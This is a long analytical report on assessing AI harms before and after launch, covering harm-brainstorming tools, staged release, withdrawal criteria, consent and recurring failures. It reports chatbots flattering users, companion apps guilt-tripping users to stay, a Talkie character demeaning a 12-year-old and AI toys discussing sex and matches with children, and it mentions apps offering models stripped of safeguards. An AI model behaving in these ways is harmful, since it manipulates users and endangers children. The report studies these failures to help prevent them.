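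Language models that help teams brainstorm a system's possible harms often give vague suggestions. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) addresses this by including examples of bad and good answers in its instructions to the model. The bad answer is "Creates bias in the system", and the good one is that the system "misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality". A team can quickly test the good answer by changing the names on some résumés.

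Farsight has the most informative test of these tools. It works inside the software where people write prompts, and shows them related news reports from the AI Incident Database. A language model also suggests uses for the application, people it could affect and ways it could harm them, and the user can edit or add to these suggestions. Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 Google employees, comparing both the full tool and a simpler version against a document that combined Microsoft's earlier guidance on modelling harm with a published list of harm types.

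Participants listed about four more harms on average while using either version of Farsight than while using the document. But that count includes harms that the language model wrote and the participant chose to keep. The harms people listed without help are a better sign of learning. Each participant listed harms from an email summariser before using Farsight or the document, and from an article summariser afterwards. The average rose by 2.4 harms for people who had used the full Farsight and by 3.0 for those who had used the simpler version, and barely changed for those who had used the document. The researchers tested this immediately after the training, so the study doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

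Seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four of the paper's authors, then rated the harms without knowing which tool had produced them. They found no significant difference between the tools in how likely or severe the harms were. This could mean that Farsight helps people identify more harms of the same quality. But the raters' agreement was barely above chance (0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so a real difference in quality could easily have gone unnoticed.

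A language model can also do the assessment by itself. For *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) gathered 91,930 articles about AI from 266 news sites in 30 countries, of which 17,590 mentioned negative effects. They gave several models descriptions of AI technologies and asked for a negative effect of each. They judged whether the answers were coherent, specific, relevant and plausible, and compared them with the kinds of effect journalists had reported. Mistral-7B, a small model they had trained on the news reports, wrote answers about as good as GPT-4's. GPT-4 and another general-purpose model missed some kinds of effect that the models trained on news covered.

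This is a useful warning against relying on one chatbot for the list. But GPT-4 was told to give a single negative effect in one sentence, and asking for 20 might have filled some of the gaps. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. News coverage is closer to real outcomes than a rater's opinion is, but journalists report fears as well as events, and they miss harms that attract little attention.

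*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool meant to find past incidents that the makers of a new product could learn from. The tool compares the product with 2,034 recorded incidents on features such as the type of technology, field of use and intended users. For an email marketing product, it picked a case in which researchers got ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method that compares only the wording of the descriptions picked a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

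GPT-4o, as judge, chose the RiskLens pick in 86.2% of 246 comparisons, and in 85.3% of 150 comparisons for products that appeared later. But RiskLens had learned from relevance scores that GPT-4o produced, so these results partly measure how well it learned to match those scores. The researchers' own choices matched GPT-4o's in 86% of a sample of 50 comparisons, which reduces this concern. After a study with 21 people, the team used the feedback to add 13 features, including vulnerable groups and local law, and to rewrite the judge's criteria. GPT-4o then chose the RiskLens pick 91.4% of the time, but because the criteria had also changed, the rise doesn't show that the picks got better.

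The 21 participants rated their own plans for assessing risk more highly after using RiskLens. The study had no comparison group, and nobody else rated the plans. People may feel better about a plan simply because they have spent another hour on it.

### Whether the listed harms later occurred

Tests of these tools mostly measure how many harms are listed or which suggestions a judge prefers, not whether the harms later occurred. There seems to be no published study that compares the stakeholder analyses from a set of launches with what happened afterwards.

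The closest study is probably Allmendinger and colleagues' comparison of company filings with 1,901 AI incidents. Filings are a poor substitute for a team's list of harms, but a better study should copy the way this one accounted for chance. A company that lists enough types of risk will match many incidents by chance, so the researchers estimated that effect by shuffling the types of risk among each company's incidents from the same year. Companies had disclosed 62% of system failures in advance, only slightly more than the 54% expected by chance, and this was the type of harm their filings covered best. For harms to society such as disinformation, they had disclosed 1%, compared with 29% expected by chance.

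Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a study that compared incidents with model cards, which are developers' descriptions of a model's uses and limits. In that study, Rao and colleagues found that developers and researchers had paid little attention to fraud and manipulation.

Allmendinger and colleagues summarise older evidence from cybersecurity. Companies' warnings about cyber risks used to be associated with later breaches, so they contained some information. The association weakened after US regulators issued guidance in 2011 that led companies to give such warnings regardless of their exposure. Stakeholder analysis could likewise become less informative if every team has to submit a list and nobody checks it.

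The RiskLens team had some of the data needed for a real test. They trained the tool on data up to October 2024 and had incidents up to June 2026, so they could have looked for products that later caused incidents like the ones the tool had picked. They might have found few, since most of the products came from Product Hunt, a site for new apps, and small apps seldom make the news.

A better test would have teams seal ranked lists of predicted harms before launch, and have outsiders compare the lists with complaints a year later. The outsiders would also compare each product's complaints with a list written for a different product, to estimate how many matches a long list gets by chance. They would need to know what each team changed, because if the photo editor's team blocks sexualised edits and none appear, the warning will look like a false alarm even though it worked.

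### Setting priorities

A common objection is that these lists grow without helping anyone decide what to do. One Farsight user felt scared and overwhelmed by the number of possible harms, and another warned that people have an "empathy quota" that a long list could use up on the wrong things.

The disagreement among Farsight's raters suggests that scoring likelihood and severity won't solve this by itself. One participant had written that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation. On a four-point scale, three raters gave this harm 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood and 1, 3 and 4 for severity. Wang and colleagues suspect that the people who gave high scores knew more about how journalists use such tools. Averaging the scores would hide any such difference in knowledge, so a team would learn more by asking the high scorers for their reasons.

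Teams can also rank harms without estimating probabilities, by asking easier questions: whether one person can cause the harm with a single request, whether the victim can undo it, and whether something similar has already happened elsewhere. For the photo editor, sexualised pictures rank highest. The team could then write stop conditions for the top few harms and accept that it will only watch for the rest. This works less well for harm that is rare or builds up slowly, and a team that relied on these questions alone would probably neglect the teenager who keeps asking for a thinner body.

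### Involving the people affected

Another objection is that the stakeholders on the list seldom take part in the analysis. In the Farsight study, the participants worked at Google and the raters were researchers or consultants. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people from the affected groups, or experts in the relevant field, would ideally have done the rating. One participant realised they had been thinking from a very American point of view, and hadn't considered that a government might use the technology to monitor people's phones.

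There is decent evidence, including the survey of people crossing the plaza, that other people notice different harms. When researchers have asked members of the public to imagine the harms of AI, their answers have included some that complement the experts' lists, such as distrust in institutions. Meta learned what actors thought of its image tool when their union complained, but it could have asked the union a month earlier.

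Whether involving people prevents harm is less clear, because the available evidence is mostly about what they say rather than what companies do in response. The choice of people also matters. Allaham and Diakopoulos point out that workers recruited online tend to list the harms that matter in their own culture. A dozen women who have been harassed online would probably be more useful to consult about the photo editor than a thousand randomly chosen users.

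Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency, involved a Māori business network in developing GovGPT, a chatbot that answers questions about public services. According to the agency's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, the network contributed examples of how people would use the chatbot and helped with a Māori-language version. Whether the network also influenced the list of harms is unknown, because the agency blacked out the stakeholder table when it released the document, on the ground that the table contained free and frank opinions.

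### Who checks the team's work

The GovGPT assessment, which uses Microsoft's template, also shows what can happen when a team assesses its own system. The project team, which included the assessment's authors, had "total responsibility" for the chatbot's safety and for deciding whether to continue or expand it. The team wrote that GovGPT might give wrong answers, and that users might get it to produce false statements and share them to defame somebody. The team planned a pop-up to warn users about the chatbot's limits. But the final summary in the released copy lists only biased output, although it is supposed to include every harm the team found. One answer in that copy still contains the placeholder "[INSERT]" where a list of languages should be.

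The document names a head of AI and a senior lawyer as reviewers, so the authors did not work entirely alone. At minimum, Microsoft's template requires the product manager to verify that the assessment is complete, but not that it is correct.

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), teams of students each completed one of three prominent impact assessment forms for an imaginary video chatbot, either a general-purpose one or one that interviewed job candidates. The study concludes that the forms could help people imagine and reduce harm, but the students questioned how well the exercise would work in practice. The study could not test this because the chatbots were never built.

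*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) addresses who should judge the result. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the paper argues that the impacts in an assessment must represent real harms as closely as possible, and that an outside forum must be able to make developers change the system. Without such a forum, a team can describe a harm accurately and do nothing about it.

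An outside reviewer usually knows the product less well than the team does and may share its blind spots, so giving them the list is not enough. Stop conditions make the reviewer's job easier. Someone who has never worked on the photo editor can check whether staff made the 300 requests, look at the resulting pictures, and refuse to approve the launch if the editor produced any picture it should not have.

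## Limited release, monitoring and withdrawal

Even when a system meets every stop condition, its maker can release it to a small group first and widen access only if no serious problem appears. This staged release is the last form of launch testing. It can reveal failures that no earlier test predicted, because people use the system for their own purposes, but it exposes them and bystanders to whatever goes wrong. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes staged release as a series of A/B tests in which the share of people with the new version grows until the company launches it fully or drops it.

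### What a smaller release saves

A release to 1% of users does 1% of the harm of a full release only if the company takes about as long to detect and reverse a fault in either case. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for software engineers, makes this assumption. In its example, a faulty version fails 20% of the time and handles 5% of the traffic, so only 1% of all requests fail. The assumption is reasonable when servers log every error, since 250 requests to the faulty version would produce about 50 errors, but it is a poor one when the company learns of failures from complaints.

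Suppose people use a new version of a chatbot 100 million times a day, and one use in 10,000 harms somebody. People report one in 100 of these harms, and the company needs 50 reports before it recognises a problem. The company then takes a day to withdraw the new version, about as long as OpenAI took to restore the previous GPT-4o in April 2025.

| | Full access | 1% access |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a day | 10,000 | 100 |
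| Reports a day | 100 | 1 |
| Time until the alarm | Half a day | 50 days |
| Failures before the alarm | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures during withdrawal | 10,000 | 100 |
| Total failures | 15,000 | 5,100 |

About 5,000 failures occur before the alarm in both cases, because that number depends only on how many reports the company needs and what share of failures people report (50 ÷ 0.01 = 5,000). The small release only spreads these failures over 50 days, but it reduces failures during the withdrawal from 10,000 to 100. The total falls by about two-thirds, which is well worth having but much less than 99%.

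In practice the small release might never trigger the alarm. If the 1% stage lasts a week, the company receives about seven reports, concludes that nothing serious has happened and gives the system to everyone. It could lower the threshold to five reports, but a popular chatbot attracts all sorts of complaints, and staff would have to investigate many that revealed no serious problem.

The better remedy is to look for failures instead of waiting to hear about them. Suppose a program checks every reply and detects half of the harmful ones, so that it flags 50 after about 100 failures. If all users have access, those 100 failures occur in about 14 minutes, and another 10,000 occur while the system is being withdrawn. If only 1% have access, the first 100 take a day, and only 100 more occur during the withdrawal. Monitoring alone therefore reduces the total from 15,000 failures to 10,100, a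 small release alone reduces it to 5,100, and the two together reduce it to 200.

Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky argued in their paper on Tay that developers of software that learns from the public have an ethical duty to monitor it closely, and that a web page for reporting problems is not enough. The calculation supports their argument, and it applies equally to a model that doesn't learn.

A monitoring program mostly finds the kinds of failure that somebody has specified in advance, though, and a staged release is meant to find the others. Staff could read conversations at random, but if one in 10,000 contained a failure, a team that read 1,000 a day would find one every ten days on average. Asking users is more promising. If regular questions raised the share of failures they report from 1% to 20%, the alarm would come after 250 failures instead of 5,000.

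### Harm that a small release doesn't contain

Staged release works by letting a few failures happen, so it is a bad way to learn about harm that nobody can undo. Suppose one use in 100 million leads to a death. A two-week trial with 1% access covers 14 million uses and has an 87% chance of ending without a death. The company would then launch, and about one person a day would die. In the other 13% of cases the trial would reveal the danger, but only because somebody had died. Uber's test programme in Tempe was small, and one of its cars still killed Elaine Herzberg. Protection against this kind of harm has to come from earlier tests or from limits on what the system can do.

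Slow harm is also hard to catch, because a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot over six months will look fine after a two-week trial. Bystanders report less than users do, since many never learn that an AI system was involved. If bystanders reported one failure in 1,000, an alarm that requires 50 reports would come after 50,000 failures. With 1% of users given access and 100 failures a day, that would take 500 days.

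Developers can't reverse the release of a model's weights, because they have no practical way to enforce restrictions on copies that other people hold. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out ways for developers to restrict a model after launch, but excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can still release an open model in stages by offering it through its own website before publishing the weights.

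### How companies limited releases in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Anthropic ran a pilot of Claude for Chrome, which lets its Claude model act in a person's web browser. The company said its own tests could not reproduce "the full complexity of how people browse in the real world" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Before offering the tool more widely, it wanted to use this staged release to find attacks it hadn't thought of.

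Most of the prominent cases in 2026 had a different purpose. In April Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because its capabilities had increased so much, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The company already knew what it was worried about. It planned to try new safeguards on a less risky model first, according to a statement quoted by Willison, who found the trade-off reasonable. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version, Fable 5, followed in less than three months, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions.

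OpenAI began its release of GPT-5.6 in June with a small group of partners, at the US government's request. Quartz (2026) reports that there were 20 partners and that the government wanted to test the security of new models before wider release. The restricted preview lasted 12 days, according to Automated Home. Sam Altman told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A 12-day preview with 20 vetted partners may well expose a security flaw, but it would reveal very little about what happens to a lonely teenager, or to a stranger whose photo somebody wants to edit, because hardly anyone like that is involved.

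A company can also withhold a model before releasing it to the public. In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Outsiders can't tell from the quoted phrase how high the bar was or whether OpenAI had set it before seeing the results.

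### Deciding in advance when to withdraw

A withdrawal criterion is the post-launch counterpart of a stop condition. It is a finding, chosen beforehand, that requires the company to restrict or withdraw the system. Software engineers already use such criteria for technical faults. Google recommends comparing the new version's error rate with the old one's, and automatically pausing or reversing the release if the two differ too much. It applies this to changes in configuration as well as code. A chatbot's standing instructions could go through the same process, which might have caught the lines that returned to Grok's instructions in July 2025.

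O'Brien and colleagues list four options milder than shutting a model down: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing a capability or feature, and prohibiting a kind of use. They want developers to decide in advance what should trigger a response and who has the authority to act. One reason is that withdrawing a model can damage a company's reputation and finances and bring legal trouble, while a competitor that keeps its model available may pull ahead. A manager who has to weigh these risks during an incident will find reasons to wait. In the paper's imaginary incident, the company learns from journalists that people are using its model to destabilise a small country, which suggests that even a good response plan depends heavily on detecting misuse.

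Li and colleagues, who found that companies' guidelines for phased release were often ad hoc and qualitative, propose a mathematical rule. The company fixes a budget *B* for the total cost of the trial and a tolerance δ, the chance it will accept of overspending:

P(total cost < *B*) ≥ 1 − δ

If the company tolerates a total risk of δ over *T* stages, it can allow each stage a risk of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/*T*). For example, a 5% tolerance over five stages allows about 1% per stage. Before each stage, an algorithm uses the results so far to choose the largest group that stays within this risk. When it estimates that the budget has been used up, nobody else gets the new version.

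The rule needs changing before anyone applies it to ethical harm. It measures harm as the net change in some business outcome among people with the new version, so small gains for a thousand users could cancel out a serious wrong to one. It also assumes that nobody's outcome depends on which version other people have, so it leaves out bystanders.

A cruder budget that counts only harm would avoid the first problem. Suppose 30,000 tests without a failure suggest a failure rate below one in 10,000, and the company will tolerate 200 harmful replies during the trial, none of them causing serious injury. It can then allow 2 million uses, or two days at 1% access in the earlier example. If close monitoring finds ten failures, the rate looks more like one in 200,000, and the remaining 190 harmful replies would allow roughly another 38 million uses. A careful team would stop well short of that, since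 the monitoring will have missed some failures. The budget also makes explicit that the company has accepted some harm, which may be why companies seem reluctant to publish one.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, the company compares a model's test results with preset levels before deployment. It also documents why it considers the risks acceptable, and foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold". Such a condition could serve as a withdrawal criterion, though it only gives the company a reason to reconsider, which is weaker than a commitment to act. The framework also applies only to severe risks, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it would not cover a chatbot that flatters users or the defamation of a tenant.

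Other companies reserve the right to withdraw a model but do not commit to using that right. Microsoft tells business customers that preview models are for testing and that it may withdraw them without notice. This makes withdrawal easier, since nobody should be relying on the models, but leaves open what would lead Microsoft to do it. Some withdrawals are unrelated to the company's own criteria. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to take models offline in June under a government order that the company disputed.

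### Learning from use, or experimenting on the public

Developers' main argument for limited release is that it is the only way to learn certain things. In support, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) cites the company's decision to pause limited internal use of a model after failures that its evaluations had missed. Delaying release also means that people go without whatever good the system would have done.

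Critics reply that a limited release is an experiment, and that researchers normally need their subjects' consent. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a blog that discusses van de Poel's work, asks why society let Apple sell the iPhone without the decade of trials it would have demanded for a new cancer drug. One answer is that a drug can kill the person who takes it and a phone usually can't, but this is less persuasive now that people ask chatbots about suicide.

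A full launch is the same experiment as a staged release, but with more subjects and often with nobody keeping records, so a staged release isn't necessarily worse. But the developers' argument shows only that a small release is better than a large one, not that the company should release the system to anybody yet.

van de Poel offers 16 conditions for deciding that. Seven are about limiting harm: the experimenters must first use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, then monitor, be able and willing to stop, contain the risks, scale up deliberately, keep the set-up flexible and avoid undermining society's resilience. Two concern benefits and responsibility: there must be reason to expect some social benefit, and it must be clear who is responsible for what. Four protect autonomy, by requiring that subjects are informed, can influence the experiment and can leave it, and that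 a democratically legitimate body approves it. The last three require protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of risks and benefits, and harm that is reversible or, failing that, compensated. He means them as a framework for argument, not a checklist, and thinks that stronger moral reasons can override any of them.

A well-run staged release does well on the first group, though the first condition in it is demanding. OpenAI could have tested the April 2025 update for sycophancy without involving users, so on this view the public should not have been the first to discover the problem.

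The conditions on autonomy are harder to meet. Someone who receives a new model in a random A/B test may not know it, and so can't choose to leave. Volunteers can, but they are a poor sample, as Microsoft's user studies for Tay suggest. Random selection also includes vulnerable people. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a release to 1% of 800 million users would include about 5,600 such people. Excluding them, if the company could identify them, would protect them during the trial but expose them at full launch to a system that nobody had tried with people like them. Van de Poel also allows including them with extra protection, such as closer monitoring.

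In *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025) turn the conditions into procedures for schools. Researchers would start with small controlled tests before moving to field experiments, and describe their stopping rules beforehand. Where a teacher hands oversight to the software, researchers would have to ask about problems instead of relying on a reporting channel. The paper is a proposal and has no results, but none of these steps is specific to schools.

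### Whether bystanders can consent

Van de Poel gives three reasons why individual informed consent doesn't work for new technology. It may be impossible to identify everyone the technology could affect. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to everybody else. And nobody can inform people about risks that are still unknown.

These reasons apply well to a self-driving car but badly to an image editor. Uber couldn't have asked everyone who might cross a road in Tempe, and a pedestrian could have withdrawn from the experiment only by staying off the streets. When a user tags a stranger's Instagram account in an image editor, the request identifies the person to ask. Her refusal would block one picture rather than the whole product, and she knows well enough what she is being asked to allow. Meta could have made its tool wait for her permission.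 Some bystanders can therefore consent, and the difficulty of asking everyone doesn't justify failing to ask an identifiable person whom the system singles out.

For the rest, the engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger proposed consent by proxy, in which the company publishes the relevant information widely and a group representing people with similar interests and exposure agrees on their behalf. Van de Poel objects that if the group must be unanimous, one member can again block the experiment, and if a majority is enough, the result may no longer count as informed consent. He instead proposes a form of collective consent, in which a democratically legitimate body approves the experiment. His framework's conditions on fairness, influence and withdrawal are meant to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people for its own benefit.

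The US government's role in the GPT-5.6 preview is perhaps the closest recent example of public approval, since officials of an elected government approved the partners. But they were concerned with security, so their approval doesn't show whether the system is fair to tenants or safe for teenagers. A body that approved trials on the public's behalf would have to consider those questions too. It would also need the power to end a trial, because pedestrians and tenants can't opt out.

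## Why the same kinds of failure return

Withdrawing a system stops it from doing more harm, but somebody else may soon launch another that fails in the same way. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, give four examples of developers who apparently did not learn from past mistakes:

- Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's labelled videos of Black men as primates in 2021.
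- Microsoft's Tay repeated hate speech in 2016, and Scatter Lab's Lee Luda insulted minorities in 2020.
- Teslas running on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles in 2018, and one hit a stationary roadworks vehicle in 2022.
- YouTube recommended violent videos to children in 2017, and TikTok recommended videos of a dangerous "blackout challenge" to young users in 2021.

### What counts as a recurrence

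A growing number of incidents doesn't show that failures recur. The AI Incident Database listed just over 400 incidents when Feffer and colleagues described it in October 2023, and 962 when Richards, Benn and Zilka downloaded it in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). But AI products spread a good deal in between. The total also depends on how many reports a few people submit, since most contributors have submitted only one and a handful have submitted hundreds. Researchers also don't agree on how to count repeats. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a repeated failure is a new incident or part of the old one.

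Under a stricter definition, which requires no counting, a failure recurs when the same mechanism causes harm in a later system whose makers could have known about the earlier one. Google and Meta seem to fit, because both companies' software mislabelled pictures of Black people and Meta had six years to learn from Google's mistake. Tay and Luda fit less well, because users dictated or taught Tay much of its abuse, whereas Luda's probably came from private messages that Scatter Lab had collected. They share only a broader fault, in that each company let its bot repeat what strangers had written without reliably checking it first.

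The same failure can truly recur even when most makers have learned to avoid it. Suppose 40 companies launch similar apps, and each has a 90% chance of avoiding a known failure. The chance that all 40 avoid it is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so at least one company will almost certainly repeat it, even though 36 will avoid it on average. To explain a recurrence, we therefore have to look at what particular makers knew and why they went ahead.

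### Sexual and dangerous content for children

Journalists and campaigners have repeatedly tested chatbots and toys that children use, so we can follow one kind of failure over several years.

Luda's suspension in January 2021 was a public warning to makers of companion chatbots that such products attract teenagers and that some users will try to draw the bots into sexual conversations. In 2023 the Shanghai company MiniMax launched Talkie, an app whose characters often have romantic undertones, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Pulls MiniMax AI Chatbot From App Store Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Osawa's *A Booming Competitor to Character.AI Plots Its Next Move* describes Talkie's core users as young people, many of whom had intimate conversations with the characters.

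*苹果紧急出手，超5000万下载量的AI聊天软件，竟把12岁女孩骂哭了* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that on New Year's Eve 2024 a mother found a conversation with a character from the AI chat app Talkie on her 12-year-old daughter's phone. The girl had asked the character for the nastiest thing it could say, and it had called her useless. When she told it she had cried, it apologised, praised her looks and said she belonged to it. The same month, another mother learned that her 13-year-old daughter was doing sexual role-play with Talkie characters every day. Talkie's rules prohibited humiliating minors and producing explicit content.

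In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would have sexual conversations with underage users. According to Fortune (2025), Meta did not deny this but called the newspaper's test "manufactured". In October, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, found disturbing characters on Character.AI, including one based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Verma (2025) describes several others. Character.AI, which already faced lawsuits, barred under-18s from open-ended chats the same year.

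The same kinds of failure next appeared in toys. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) notes that the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that surveys the toy market every year, first included AI toys in its 2025 report. A toy from the Singapore company FoloToy talked to testers about finding and lighting matches and, when prompted, discussed sex in depth. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its technology because FoloToy had broken OpenAI's rules. FoloToy later resumed sales with a chatbot from ByteDance, according to ForkLog. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews children's media, advised against AI toys for children aged five and under.

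PIRG tested AI toys again in November 2026, and some still discussed sex or explained how to find kitchen knives or light a match. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* that NBC News easily got a plush cat to describe gang rape and executions.

Late that month, Apple removed Talkie from its App Store worldwide. About a week later, Amazon was removing most AI toys for children. The table shows what the makers of each product could have known.

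| Product | When people could get it | Already public |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie | From 2023 | Luda's teenage following and the sexual conversations |
| FoloToy's toy | By November 2025 | The lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, and the tests of Meta's chatbots |
| FoloToy's toy with a new chatbot | After November 2025 | PIRG's test of FoloToy's own product |
| HereHaven and Seewa AI, two small companion apps | From January and March 2026 | The lawsuits against Character.AI and its ban for under-18s |
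| Toys that failed in PIRG's second test | By November 2026 | PIRG's first test |

Some of the toys may have gone on sale before anyone published a test, and keeping an unsafe toy on sale after a warning is a slightly different fault from launching one. The toys and the companion apps also seem to fail in different ways. A toy probably passes a small child's question to a model that answers as if an older person had asked, while a companion character keeps up a romance because that is its role. So there are two chains of repeated failure. Toys in 2026 repeated the failures of toys in 2025, and the new companion apps began doing what Character.AI had tried to stop.

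### Five explanations

People who complain that AI companies never learn may mean different things. Five explanations for the repeated failures are common, and each implies a prediction that we can compare with the evidence.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Makers do not know about past cases. | Publicity reduces repeats, and companies seldom repeat their own failures. |
| They know, but a favourable metric or a deadline wins. | Staff raised the problem before launch, and the harmful behaviour improved the numbers. |
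| Other people bear the cost. | Makers act when the problem threatens their own business. |
| They repair one output and not its kind. | A similar failure soon appears in a slightly different form. |
| Nobody investigates and shares the causes. | Repeats are rarer in fields where investigators publish what went wrong. |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same launch, but it matters which is strongest, because a course on AI ethics would help with the first but not the third.

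### What makers know

Feffer and colleagues favour the first explanation. They argue that practitioners who have never heard of earlier harms fail to imagine similar ones, and they tried to address this with an 80-minute class session at their university. Students browsed different parts of the AI Incident Database, and each chose an incident and worked out who was responsible and who was harmed. Teams of four then found a recent incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it. Afterwards, students had a better sense of how large and severe AI harms are, and felt more urgency about safe design and accountability.

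The study covered one small class of students who already cared enough about the subject to take an optional course. It measured what they thought about AI harm, not whether they would build anything differently. A more direct test would be to give two groups the same product to design, show past incidents to only one group, and compare the flaws in their designs.

Studies of people who build AI provide some support for this explanation. In a 2019 survey by Holstein and colleagues, cited by Feffer and colleagues, over half of the machine-learning practitioners said they had found serious problems only after deploying a system. In the Farsight interviews at Google, only employees with expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harm as they worked. But these people may have lacked knowledge of their own systems rather than of other people's. For example, a developer who knows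 all about Tay may still not notice that a new product will insult people.

Ignorance is a poor explanation for several of the repeated failures. Tesla must have known about its own crashes, although different engineers may have been working on the software by 2022. FoloToy knew about the test of its own toy. The developers of the small companion apps knew why Character.AI's younger users were looking for an alternative, and recruited them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) quotes Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven and said its core users were about 16 to 25: "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it."

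Ignorance is more plausible for a toymaker that buys access to a language model and has never built a chatbot. But even a toymaker's ignorance became harder to believe after November 2025, when the national press covered the story about the toy and the matches.

### Metrics and costs

OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update because users liked it, although some testers felt that something was off. Meta may have made a similar choice. Fortune reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had pushed to loosen the chatbots' guardrails to make them more interactive, and that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. If so, someone at Meta had considered the issue, and knowing about past cases would not have settled it.

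Companies that make companion apps have a particularly strong reason to ignore such warnings, because the harmful behaviour can improve the metrics they track. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps, including Talkie and Character.AI. In 37.4% of cases, the chatbot replied with emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In a follow-up study, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A company that judges versions of its chatbot by time spent would tend to choose the more manipulative one, even if nobody there had asked for manipulation.

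Minh Luong, who built an app called OpenCharacter, told the Bureau that all the incentives were to keep people on it for longer. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs another app, said stronger age checks would only drive users away. They were among four small developers who agreed to talk to a reporter, so the group may not be typical, but they had little reason to invent motives that make them look bad.

Much of what returns in these cases is therefore not a failure in this report's sense, because the developer knew about the harm and accepted it. For example, a developer may know that 16-year-olds are having sexual conversations with its app, but keep a weak age check because a better one would drive customers away. To outsiders, that decision can look exactly like an oversight.

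The third explanation, that the harm falls on other people, fits the history of Talkie well. Parents had found abusive and sexual chats by December 2024. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, had warned that young people might come across unsuitable content on the app. A newspaper report reproduced by the Australian Psychological Society described a character that encouraged a 13-year-old to "shower" with it. Meanwhile, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026) reports, the app grew to 11 million monthly users. People spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on Talkie and its Chinese counterpart.

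Reporters from the Bureau and Australia's ABC News asked Apple for comment on Talkie. Apple responded by removing the app, citing sexual content, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). Cedar News' *AI companion app blocked in Australia after ABC investigation* (2026) reports that Talkie blocked web users in Australia and the UK within days. The harm to children had continued for at least 23 months, but the company behind Talkie made its most visible change after losing access to iPhone users.

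Until then, an 18+ rating had been the main barrier, but a survey by the British regulator Ofcom found that about 3% of UK children aged 8 to 14 had visited Talkie in a single month.

Apple's decision may have mattered partly because it brought the problem to the attention of senior people at MiniMax, but the company had already written rules against this behaviour. Amazon's decision fits the third explanation too. PIRG had warned about AI toys a year earlier, and Amazon acted after more than 150 organisations and experts wrote to it during the Christmas shopping season. The securities-filing study also found that only about 1% of incidents led a company to revise its risk warning to mention what had happened, as one would expect if most incidents cost the company little.

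Miko, a company that sells educational robots for children aged 5 to 10, is a partial counterexample. In PIRG's 2026 tests, its Miko 3 was less likely than before to discourage testers from ending a conversation, and parents could turn off the chatbot entirely. Miko says PIRG named it the platform with the most consistent safeguards. Perhaps Miko made these changes because it sells to parents, who notice when a robot pressures their child to stay, while a free app can succeed with users whose parents have never heard of it. But Miko's toys were among those that Amazon removed, according to the campaign group Fairplay. If Amazon removes the safer toys along with the worst ones, other toymakers have less reason to copy Miko's improvements. Amazon's new requirement that brands get approval in advance could restore that reason, depending on what Amazon asks of them.

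### Repairs that leave the problem in place

OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy solved the problem for OpenAI, whose models were no longer telling children about matches through that toy, but it didn't ensure that the toy was safe. A chatbot from ByteDance might behave better or worse with a five-year-old. FoloToy could find out only by testing it with the kinds of question that PIRG had asked, and changing the supplier would fix the toy only if the new model passed.

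Character.AI's ban was much broader than deleting the Epstein character or adding a few words to a filter. The company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats at all. But this too moved some of the problem elsewhere, as teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit and developers answered them. Luong says he got his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. His app let people plug in models with their safeguards removed, which would "pretty much say anything".

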